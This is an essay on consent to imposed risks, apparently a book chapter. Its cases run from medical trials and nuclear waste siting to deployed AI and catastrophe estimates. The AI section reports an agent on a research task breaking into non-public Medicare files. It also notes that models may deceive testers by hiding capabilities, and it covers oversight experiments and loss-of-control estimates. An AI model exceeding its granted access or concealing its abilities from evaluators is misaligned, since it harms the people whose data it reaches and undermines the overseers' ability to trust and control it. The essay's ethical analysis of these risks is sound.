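Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree if asked under suitable conditions. The philosopher Douglas MacLean discussed this idea in "Risk and Consent" (1982), which concerns centralised decisions, where one authority decides on a risk for many people. He thought such decisions need some justification based on consent, but officials can rarely get consent directly. They can look for signs of it in the risks people already tolerate, as Starr did with accident statistics, or they can consider what people would rationally accept.

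The second method avoids Starr's mistake of treating exposure as acceptance, but consent then adds very little to the justification. If officials conclude that a rational resident would accept a launch because the risk is tiny and the satellite useful, their case depends on those two reasons and would be just as strong if they never mentioned her agreement.

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this objection in "The Original Position" (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

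Dworkin also explained why people find imagined agreements persuasive. Two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. The one who is about to win wants to play on, and the other says that they would both have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. That is true, and it shows that throwing in the hand is so obviously fair that only someone who expected to win it would object. But the winner still never promised to do so. Hypothetical consent is therefore a useful test of fairness. It can support the claim that a launch is part of a fair exchange, but it cannot count as the resident's permission.

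Medicine relies on hypothetical consent in emergencies. Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, explains that doctors may treat an unconscious patient partly because the law assumes he would have agreed in order to save his life. But an Illinois court held that doctors may not rely on this assumption if they have reason to believe he would refuse. The assumption is acceptable because the patient cannot answer, whereas the resident can answer for herself. If she says no, the claim that a more rational version of her would have said yes can hardly stand in for her consent.

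### Compensation

Nozick considered paying people because they had been put at risk without their consent. Economists often go further and treat a payment as evidence that people have consented. In theory, employers must pay more for dangerous work, so the extra pay shows what workers think the danger is worth. If workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for another $1,000, the implied value of preventing one death is

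$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000.

Regulators use figures of this kind to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has objected that hazard pay often fails to show that workers consented to the risk. The extra pay is an average, and while workers with strong unions and good alternatives may get it, many poor workers in dangerous jobs get little or nothing. Workers may also not know the danger, or may have no safer job to go to, in which case the wage mainly reflects how few choices they had. Some hazard pay does show consent, since a well-informed diver who turns down safer work for a higher wage has surely consented. But a regulator cannot use the extra pay that diver accepted to price the risk for people who never had the choice.

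Payments to towns that host dangerous facilities raise similar problems, and Shrader-Frechette also applied her objections to nuclear waste. Scientists are uncertain what buried waste will do over thousands of years, so it is hard to inform the neighbours properly. Many of the people at risk are not yet born, so they can neither consent nor be paid.

The terms of the payment matter too. Payment may fairly compensate people who will get nuclear waste whether or not they agree, but it cannot secure their consent. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a national repository. It offered the state $10 million a year before any waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards, provided Nevada gave up its right to object. Nevada never took the money, and when it objected in 2002, Congress overruled it.

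Offering money can even make people less willing to accept a risk. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports on a survey in a Swiss community that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste repository. About 51% of residents said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that the government would pay each resident several thousand francs a year, support fell to about 25%. Many residents had apparently been willing to accept the site as a public duty, and the offer made it look more like a bribe. People might behave differently with real money in front of them, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that enough money will always produce agreement.

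### Why medical consent does not carry over to groups

The remaining substitute is collective consent, in which a vote, a representative body or a consultation authorises a risk for a whole group. Some writers on engineering and business ethics have presented this as informed consent on a larger scale, but Hansson argued in 2006 that the comparison fails.

Hansson gave three main reasons. Two are the difficulties that distinguish the resident from a patient: nobody can say precisely whom a project affects, and giving each of those people a veto is unrealistic. The third is that informed consent only lets people say yes or no to a finished proposal, when those affected have an interest in shaping the project and its alternatives from the start. He did think that informed consent could work between a company and individual customers or employees.

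The third reason is the most original, and it applies even where the first two don't. Suppose an operator could identify every resident and all of them agreed to a flight path over their town. They might still have a complaint if the operator had never shown them an alternative route over the sea.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, set aside the number of people affected and found other differences between medicine and technology. Almost everyone shares medicine's aim of health, but people disagree about what a technology is for. Opponents of 3G phone masts in the 2000s, for example, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Doctors also test treatments under controlled conditions, so a patient can usually accept the experts' description of the risk and decide only whether to take it. Descriptions of a new technology's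 risks depend on disputed assumptions about how people will use it and what might go wrong. A patient who goes to a hospital has also already accepted the basic ideas of modern medicine, while neighbours of a phone mast have accepted nothing comparable.

Asveld concluded that decisions about technology need much wider debate than medical ones, but that each person's judgement should be less binding. European governments already worked roughly this way when they invited ordinary people to assess new technologies. The participants learned about the risks and gave opinions, which experts could ignore.

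The first half of this conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so, because it gives people the least power over the risks that are most open to argument. Disputed assumptions about the size of a risk are a reason not to let one worried neighbour decide, but they are equally a reason not to leave the decision to the developer's experts. It seems better to let experts estimate the danger, with their assumptions open to challenge, and to give the public some binding say over whether to accept it.

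How well a collective decision replaces individual consent depends on the details. Five questions bring most of them out:

1. Who counts as affected?
2. What did the organisers tell them?
3. Was "no" a real option?
4. What happens to the people who are outvoted?
5. Who speaks for outsiders and for future people?

### Medical trials on people who cannot be asked

Researchers in American emergency medicine sometimes test treatments on patients who have not consented. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* has allowed this since 1996 under strict conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, the available treatments must be "unproven or unsatisfactory", and the trial must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. Consent must also be impossible to get in time, because the patients are too ill to give it, treatment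 has to start before anyone can reach a legal representative, and nobody can tell in advance who will need treatment.

Researchers must still try to reach a representative, or a relative who can object, while there is time. They must tell patients afterwards what happened and that they can leave the trial. Before the trial starts, they must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publicise its risks and expected benefits in those communities. A review board must approve the trial, and an independent committee monitors the data.

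*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how one trial met these requirements. The trial compared two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Researchers surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. They also held nine town halls, attended by 156 people, and nine smaller sessions with 82 people, many of whom had experience of critical illness. Social media advertisements, viewed more than 1.2 million times, explained how to ask for a bracelet that would keep the wearer out of the trial. All this cost about $19,000 per site.

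The consultation was thorough by the standards of such trials, but 1.2 million views is much less impressive than it looks, because only about 1.4% of views led to a click at the five sites that reported clicks. Someone who scrolled past the advertisement and later arrived by ambulance would not have known that she could have asked for a bracelet.

About 92% of people surveyed agreed with enrolling patients without consent or were indifferent to it. If the other 8% objected, and the patients had similar views, then the trial enrolled roughly

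0.08 × 2,365 ≈ 190

people who would have objected. Most of them would never have heard of the bracelet. In this trial they lost little, because doctors already used both drugs every day and would have given them one or the other anyway.

The stakes are often higher. In a trial of plasma for badly injured patients in air ambulances, the death rate was 9.8 percentage points lower among those who received it, according to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. An earlier trial tested a blood substitute called DCLHb and used the exception to informed consent when necessary. *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock* (1999) reports that 24 of the 52 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 8 of the 46 who received salt solution. Nobody could have told the community this in advance, because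 the trial was run to find out how the treatment would affect patients.

Another blood substitute, PolyHeme, led to a dispute about the exception itself. In the 2000s its maker, Northfield Laboratories, ran a trial in which ambulance crews gave patients in shock from blood loss either PolyHeme or salt solution. Few people objected to this part, because the ambulances carried no blood. But after reaching hospital, patients on PolyHeme kept receiving it instead of blood, up to six units over twelve hours. Staff tried to get consent at that point, but if they could not, the patient stayed in the trial.

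Three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected in an open letter to the review boards. Grassley (2006), who chaired the US Senate's finance committee, forwarded it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They supported emergency trials without consent and thought PolyHeme was worth comparing with blood. But they argued that the exception to consent no longer applied once patients reached a hospital, where blood was available, so the comparison needed the patients' consent. They also suspected that the twelve hours without blood imitated battlefield conditions. If so, injured civilians were taking an additional risk mainly to benefit soldiers overseas.

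Northfield had a legal defence under 1998 FDA guidance, which counted an existing treatment as "unproven or unsatisfactory" if experts did not know whether the new one was better or worse. Blood worked in about 75% of cases, and some doctors suspected that transfusions contributed to organ failure. Stonecipher concluded that the trial arguably satisfied the guidance but not a reasonable reading of the regulation. The critics had the better argument. Almost any treatment could be improved, so Northfield's reading would let researchers test a rival to nearly any emergency treatment without patients' consent. Patients also have much more reason to want a say when doctors are withholding a treatment that usually works.

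Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the other patients had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xiao and Xia (2026), in *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, report that the FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in 2009. They also report that the typical patient reached hospital in 26 minutes, so the trial's conditions were hardly like those in the remote places where a blood substitute would be most useful.

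Public disclosure should have given people a chance to object to the hospital phase. But Bioethics Today's *A Bloody Mess* said that most people in the trial's communities did not seem to know about the trial. It is also hard to say who belongs to those communities. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* points out that the rule defines the community by both place and medical condition, and almost anyone might be in a car crash. A tourist who crashed in a trial city would be enrolled like anyone else, even though nobody had consulted her or told her about the trial.

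Institutions disagree about whether the consultation counts as consent. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains that in essence the community "consents". *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* holds that consultation is neither community consent nor a proxy for it. The second view is more accurate, because the people at the town halls could not refuse the trial for anyone, and only the review board could stop it. Their advice did change how the sedative trial's staff approached patients and families, although the researchers kept no count of the changes. Patients also had voting seats on the trial's steering committee, which partly meets Hansson's third objection. The emergency, the prospect of benefit and the outside supervision justify these trials. Consultation improves them, but it does not mean that the patients agreed to take part.

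### Canada's nuclear waste site

Canada relied much more on permission when it looked for a place to bury its used nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the industry funds, promised to build only where it had "informed and willing hosts". According to CTV News' *Northern Ont. community votes in favour of hosting nuclear waste site*, 22 communities came forward when the process began in 2010. By 2024 the NWMO had narrowed the search to two areas of Ontario. Global News reported that the NWMO would require approval from both the municipality and the local First Nation.

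One of the municipalities was Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people. According to NWMO's *Township of Ignace confirms it is a willing host community*, an outside consultant ran the public discussions, and residents aged 16 and over could vote. A volunteer committee then considered the results and advised the council, which agreed to host the site. Nearly 78% of voters had said yes in April, according to NWONewsWatch's *Wabigoon Lake gave an overwhelming yes chief says*.

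The First Nation, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, voted yes in November 2024 after studying the proposal for more than a decade under a "Learn More Agreement" with NWMO. YourKenora's *Wabigoon says "yes" to NWMO site selection process* noted that the exact totals were not public, though the chief, Clayton Wetelainen, said the share in favour was higher than in Ignace.

Members of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted on whether the Nation would enter "site characterization", a detailed study of the site, according to Saugeen Times' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation issues a statement on proposed DGR*. The Nation said that its yes vote "does not signify approval of the project", in a statement quoted in Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024). NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* makes a stronger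 claim, that members "confirmed their willingness to host the project". Mary Schloendorff, by her account, agreed to an examination and not to an operation, and a community can likewise agree to a study without agreeing to the project. Asking for agreement in stages is sensible because the study may find problems, but it works only if the Nation can still refuse when the study is finished.

Refusal was a more realistic option here than in most decisions about dangerous technology, because NWMO had another possible area and one refusal would not have stopped the whole project. In the municipality of South Bruce, only 51.2% voted yes, a margin of 78 votes. The First Nation there had not yet voted when NWMO chose the Ignace area, so NWMO never had to decide what it would do if every community refused.

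The agreements promised the towns large payments, which makes their consent harder to judge. But Ignace could refuse the waste along with the money, an option Nevada did not have.

The process gave less say to people outside the two communities. Most of Canada's used fuel is in southern Ontario, more than a thousand kilometres away by road, and vehicles will carry it past many towns that had no vote. The risk to each town is probably small, and giving each one a veto would make it impossible to move the waste anywhere. But the towns still have a claim to be consulted about routes and precautions.

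In Ignace, more than a fifth of voters said no and will live near the site anyway unless they move. They have many years to do so before it opens, but their houses may be harder to sell. A payment to the town does not necessarily help them. It would be fairer to promise a good price to people who want to sell their homes and leave.

### Modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

A dengue outbreak in Key West in 2009 led the local mosquito control district to consider releasing genetically modified male mosquitoes bred by the British company Oxitec. The males don't bite, and their offspring with wild females die before they can breed, so the local population shrinks. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that only half of Key West residents had heard of the plan, despite considerable publicity, and only half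 of those supported it.

In 2016, federal regulators cleared a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a Florida suburb of about 1,000 people. WUSF (2016) reported that local opposition then led the district's board to call a non-binding referendum. Key Haven's voters voted on whether they favoured a trial there, and the county voted on a similar question (ContagionLive, *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*). Key Haven voted against by 419 to 224, while the county voted in favour by 23,218 to 16,912 (Florida Politics, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*).

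So the answer depended on who counted as affected. Key Haven would have had the mosquitoes, but everyone in the county might benefit if the method worked. If the board had held only the county vote, the majority of more than 6,000 would have hidden Key Haven's 419 objections. The board respected both results. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that a contract with Oxitec passed by three votes to two, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials approved the trial for somewhere else in the Keys.

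The release did not happen for several years, and by then Oxitec was proposing to use a second generation of mosquitoes, whose male offspring survive while the females die. The board approved a trial of these in August 2020 by four votes to one, before anyone had chosen a location. Keys Weekly reported that more than 30 people signed up to speak at the online meeting, and only five spoke in favour. Many opponents repeated the slogan "I do not consent". Some asked for another referendum, which no board member supported. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, said the decision was "our job and our job alone", and pointed out that 47 residents had caught dengue.

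Goodman had a fair point about dengue, because leaving things as they were also exposed people to a risk without their consent, as did spraying more insecticide. Thirty self-selected speakers are a poor guide to what a county thinks. But the 2016 vote did not authorise this trial, since it concerned a different mosquito and was four years old. The board had the legal power to decide without a new vote, so it has to justify the trial by its own authority as an elected body.

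In 2021 the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District and Oxitec announced six mosquito release sites on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys. Milius describes toaster-sized boxes of eggs on private suburban land. Owners could refuse a box, but they could not keep out mosquitoes from a neighbour's. Researchers in Australia faced the same problem when they released mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, a bacterium that helps to stop them spreading dengue. *Scaled deployment of Wolbachia to protect the community from dengue* explains that they had asked individuals for consent in Cairns, but found this unsuitable for a release across the whole city of Townsville. They replaced individual consent with a "Public Acceptance Model", rightly calling it acceptance rather than consent. The model committed them to sharing information, involving everyone with an interest and responding to concerns.

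Scholars disagree about how democratic the Florida process was. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* sets out both sides. Residents could vote and petition officials, and nobody forced the trial on Key Haven. But three federal agencies in turn claimed authority over the trial, so opponents could not easily tell whom to address. The agencies received more than 3,000 comments, and it is unclear what they did with the comments. Critics also doubt that the votes reflected what residents thought, because both Oxitec and environmental groups had campaigned hard.

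Outvoted residents near the release sites could avoid the trial only by moving. This is easier to defend because the trial could be undone. Leal, in *Arboviral Disease Prevention & Management in the Florida Keys*, reports that mosquito numbers fell in the release areas, and that a few months after the releases ended the district could no longer find the modified genes. Leal directs the district, so she is not a neutral judge. But if she is right, later residents will be able to make their own decision. By August 2025, according to WPLG Local 10's *How biotech helps Florida Keys prevent mosquito-borne diseases* (2025), the district was trying another method, releasing males infected with Wolbachia.

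### Outvoted people, outsiders and future generations

A majority vote settles what a group will do, but it does not show that the minority agreed. Someone who votes no has explicitly refused. Taking part in the vote does not mean she consented to the result, because she may have voted only to make losing less likely.

One defence of majority rule is that majorities tend to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this defence with the Condorcet jury theorem, an answer to Plato's complaint that voters are no more fit to govern than patients are to prescribe medicine. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters about 99.9% of the time.

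This is a good reason to consult many people on a question with a correct answer, such as whether a site is likely to leak. It matters much less for deciding whether a danger is worth accepting, since two well-informed people can reasonably give different answers for themselves. The theorem also implies that if misleading advertising leaves each voter with only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

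A better defence of majority voting is that some matters need a single decision, and a vote gives each person an equal share in it. A town either has a repository or does not. If 78% want it and 22% do not, letting the minority decide would give each of its members more power than anyone in the majority. The outvoted should therefore usually put up with the result, but they did not choose the risk. They are still owed every protection due to people who never consented, including strict limits on individual risk, a fair share of the benefits and compensation for harm. This defence does not cover a majority that votes itself the benefits and puts the danger in one poor neighbourhood.

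Outsiders present a different problem, because someone must first decide who may vote. A small electorate leaves out people who bear some of the danger, but expanding it can allow them to outvote the people who bear most of it, as the county would have outvoted Key Haven. Requiring agreement at both levels, as NWMO did with each municipality and First Nation, is a reasonable compromise. It protects those most exposed, though it makes refusal more likely and can leave a useful project without a site.

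Nobody can get consent from future people, and some philosophers think it is confused even to speak of them as consenting or refusing. That does not make it permissible to impose any risk on them. Canada's nuclear waste will be dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted, and leaving it in storage above ground would also put later generations at risk, since they would have to keep guarding it. The voters of Ignace were therefore choosing for people who had no say. The best they could do was to choose what those people would have most reason to accept, and to leave them able to change it where possible. Hypothetical consent is most useful here, because nobody is available to contradict it, but it is still only a test of whether the living are treating their successors fairly.

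Collective consent can therefore answer the argument against imposing risk, but only for people whom the deciding body is entitled to represent, and only if that body was properly informed and could have refused. Ignace's vote comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for the people of Ignace, but no vote has come close for a danger that crosses every border. The Trinity test in July 1945 would have needed the agreement of a body entitled to represent the whole world, and even the United Nations did not exist yet.

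## Can the public consent to the risks of deployed AI?

AI companies work much more openly than the physicists behind the Trinity test did. Hundreds of millions of people use their products, and several company leaders have said publicly that more advanced systems might kill everyone. People therefore have at least some chance to accept or refuse the risk. The risks they have accepted depend on whether they use AI themselves or are only affected by other people's use. If an advanced system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, everyone is at risk, including people who have never used a computer.

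### Users and the people around them

Someone who uses a chatbot is roughly in the position of the paying passenger. She can learn that it makes mistakes and decide how much to rely on it. Her consent may be weak, since she has probably not read the terms of service, and it is weaker if her employer requires her to use the product. It also covers only the product's risks to herself. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), said in a September episode that he likes using AI within limits but wishes nobody had invented it. These views are consistent, because companies would go on developing AI even if he stopped using it.

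People who avoid AI can still be affected by it. In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an OpenAI agent working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it opened both public and non-public files.

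The damage seems to have been small. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But the government heard about the breach only in September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been breached. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts recording delays by officials in Canberra as well.

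This case is simpler than a rocket launch in one respect, because the government had already refused permission by closing some of the files to the public, and the agent accessed them anyway. Ordinary Australians had no say. For about three months they could not even ask what the agent had seen, because nobody had told them about the incident.

Driverless cars also affect people who never agreed to them, but may make those people safer. Waymo, the largest American operator, compared more than 270 million miles of driverless travel up to June 2026 with the record of comparable human drivers and found 82% fewer injury crashes, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. This is the company's own analysis, and its evidence on deaths is weaker. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a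 reliable comparison.

Waymo's passengers choose to ride, but nobody asked pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers for their consent. Nobody asks for it before licensing another human driver either. If Waymo's figure is roughly right, a pedestrian who vetoed its cars would choose a larger risk over a smaller one. The exchange looks fair by Hansson's standard, and the state can end it. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

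### The case that nobody has agreed to a catastrophe

The argument from consent is much stronger when the possible harm is everyone's death. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, and points out that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people who would be put at risk.

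Häggström accepts that a product that helps millions of people is worth far more than five minutes, but he replies that the possible loss also rises, from four lives to eight billion. His essay is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed the release. That is some evidence about the risk from GPT-5 but very little about the risk from more capable systems.

Häggström asks for democratic consent from the population as a whole and, like Hansson, does not think every person should have a veto. The consent would have to be given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote that neither condition held in 2025. He adds that companies would need this consent even if their systems turned out to be safe, because the companies expect to transform work and most of society.

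Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without permission. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had already made the comparison in the Nautilus article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17%, which is within the range at least one company leader has given for an AI catastrophe.

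Firing at someone in a game of Russian roulette is wrong even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Similarly, a good outcome from deploying AI would not show that imposing the risk on the public was justified. But the target gains nothing from the game, whereas people could gain a great deal from advanced AI, so the comparison works best for those who would get little of the benefit.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that people could not consent even if companies asked them, because consent requires understanding and nobody can predict or explain what a superintelligent system would do. On The Great Simplification, he contrasted such a system with a tool that schedules flights. A developer can check that the tool never books a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody can check in advance that everything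 a superintelligent system might invent in physics will be harmless.

Yampolskiy's argument is too broad if it applies to all AI. Anyone can predict that a chess program will beat its opponent, even though the opponent can't predict its individual moves. The crash rate of Waymo's cars can be measured, even though nobody can foresee each turn they will make. A passenger on a new rocket can also consent to unknown risks, but only within the limits of one flight in one vehicle. The argument is persuasive for a superintelligent system, which would have no such limits and for which the record of weaker systems might be a poor guide.

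Testing before release can tell the public only part of what it would need to know. Häggström gives three reasons:

- No finite set of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet.
- A model that can deceive its testers may hide what it is able to do.
- The testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe to use.

His conclusion that the tests are, strictly speaking, useless is too strong, because a failed test reveals a problem even if a pass proves little. But a company that tells the public its model passed has not told them that the model is safe.

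### Deployment as an experiment

If some risks appear only in use, then releasing a technology is partly an experiment on the people around it. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, drew this conclusion in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He did not require each person's consent. He proposed sixteen conditions, based on the principles of medical ethics, which include the following:

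- There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.
- The organisers monitor and contain the risks, expand gradually, and are able and willing to stop.
- The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw.
- A democratically legitimate body approves it.
- The hazards and benefits are fairly shared, and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Waymo comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It has expanded city by city, it counts its crashes, and regulators can take its cars off the road. Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, since a pedestrian can't easily avoid the streets. The Medicare breach was a worse experiment because OpenAI did not contain the agent and the people affected learned about it months later.

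A system that might kill everyone cannot meet the last condition, because nobody could reverse the harm or compensate the victims. Gradual expansion would help only if the danger also grew gradually and there were warning signs that people noticed. Van de Poel's approach therefore offers a good way to release many AI products without everyone's consent, but it does not extend to systems with this risk.

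### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25% in 2023. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, Fridman, who interviews many AI engineers, said that those building the leading systems would put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 1% to 20%. Yampolskiy put it above 99.99%. He has since explained that such figures express his belief that nobody can control a superintelligence. They are not measurements, and they apply only if somebody builds one.

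More systematic surveys also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but 10% among other respondents who were asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference suggests that many of these numbers are rough impressions that depend on the wording of the question.

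Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave ratings in three rounds and could revise them after seeing other people's reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

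Here a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That is far short of extinction, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The risks also overlap, so nobody should add them up. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would give an

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

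The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of an extremely powerful AI. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this probability the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They used results from four games to model weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. When the stronger system had a large advantage, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in the other three. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90% if companies race to build such systems.

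The name is a little unfortunate, since Bethe said Compton had made up his famous figure. A calculation is still better than a guess, because critics can see which assumptions produce the result. This one depends on the assumption that performance in simple games is a good guide to controlling a superintelligence, and the result varies greatly with the choice of game.

| Source | Estimate | Of what |
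|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | 5% or 10% | Extinction or permanent loss of human power |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years, from dangerous AI capabilities |
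| Tegmark | Above 90% | Loss of control, if companies race |
| Yampolskiy | Above 99% | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence |

Nobody has a record of successfully predicting events like these. People who expect disaster are more likely to study it, and company leaders have commercial reasons to exaggerate their products' power and to play down the danger. An average of these figures would mean little, because they describe different events. But even sceptical forecasters gave a probability that would be alarming for almost any other technology.

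### Comparing AI with a rocket launch

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%. Each person's risk from AI would then be

0.01 ÷ 0.000001 = 10,000

times the FAA's individual limit of one in a million. The average number of deaths would be 80 million. When the chance is tiny, Häggström hesitates to forbid a technology on this kind of calculation alone, because decision theorists disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. At 1% that doubt matters much less, since the chance is no longer tiny.

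The comparison exaggerates the gap in one way, because the FAA's limit covers a single launch and the 1% might cover a century. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same risk a person would face from 100 launches a year at the FAA's limit. Launch estimates also draw on a long record of failures, while the 1% is a matter of opinion.

The most important omission is the benefit to the people at risk. Residents get little from any one launch, so even a small danger needs a good justification. Heart patients commonly accept a 1% chance of dying in surgery, also 10,000 times the launch limit, because they expect to live longer. If AI could benefit the people it endangers as much as surgery benefits these patients, a limit of one in a million would be far too strict.

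The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has tried to say how much risk the benefits justify. He calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI her "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

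0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

The risks of successive releases may not be independent, since a successful release can show that a safety method works. But a company that calls a 2% risk acceptable for its next model still has to say how many more such models it and its competitors will release.

### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make human extinction from AI a serious subject of study, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that deciding whether to develop superintelligence is like deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, not like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. A superintelligence that served human interests might cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

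Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, she would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that AI kills everyone immediately. Building it increases her life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk would be about 33% (1 − 40/60) for the average person, 25% for someone with 60 years left, and 80% for someone with five years left.

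Bostrom's later models are more cautious. They account for safety research that reduces the risk over time, and for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He notes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. In many of these models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

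This reply is serious because it shows that people might reasonably accept a risk far above any launch limit. It also shows that refusing AI could lead to deaths, and nobody has asked people with incurable cancers whether they accept a slower search for a cure.

But a surgeon still needs the patient's consent to operate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's arithmetic cannot refute it. A defender could say that the calculation only informs the patient, who still makes the decision, but then it gives no one permission to go ahead before the patient has decided.

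The comparison with surgery also treats humanity as one patient, although a single operation would affect eight billion people whose prospects without it differ greatly. A surgeon who could operate only on a whole ward at once could not rely on the consent of the patient nearest death. People who die of ageing can leave children and grandchildren, but a failed operation on humanity would leave nobody. Bostrom's calculation sets future generations aside, though many people care about them.

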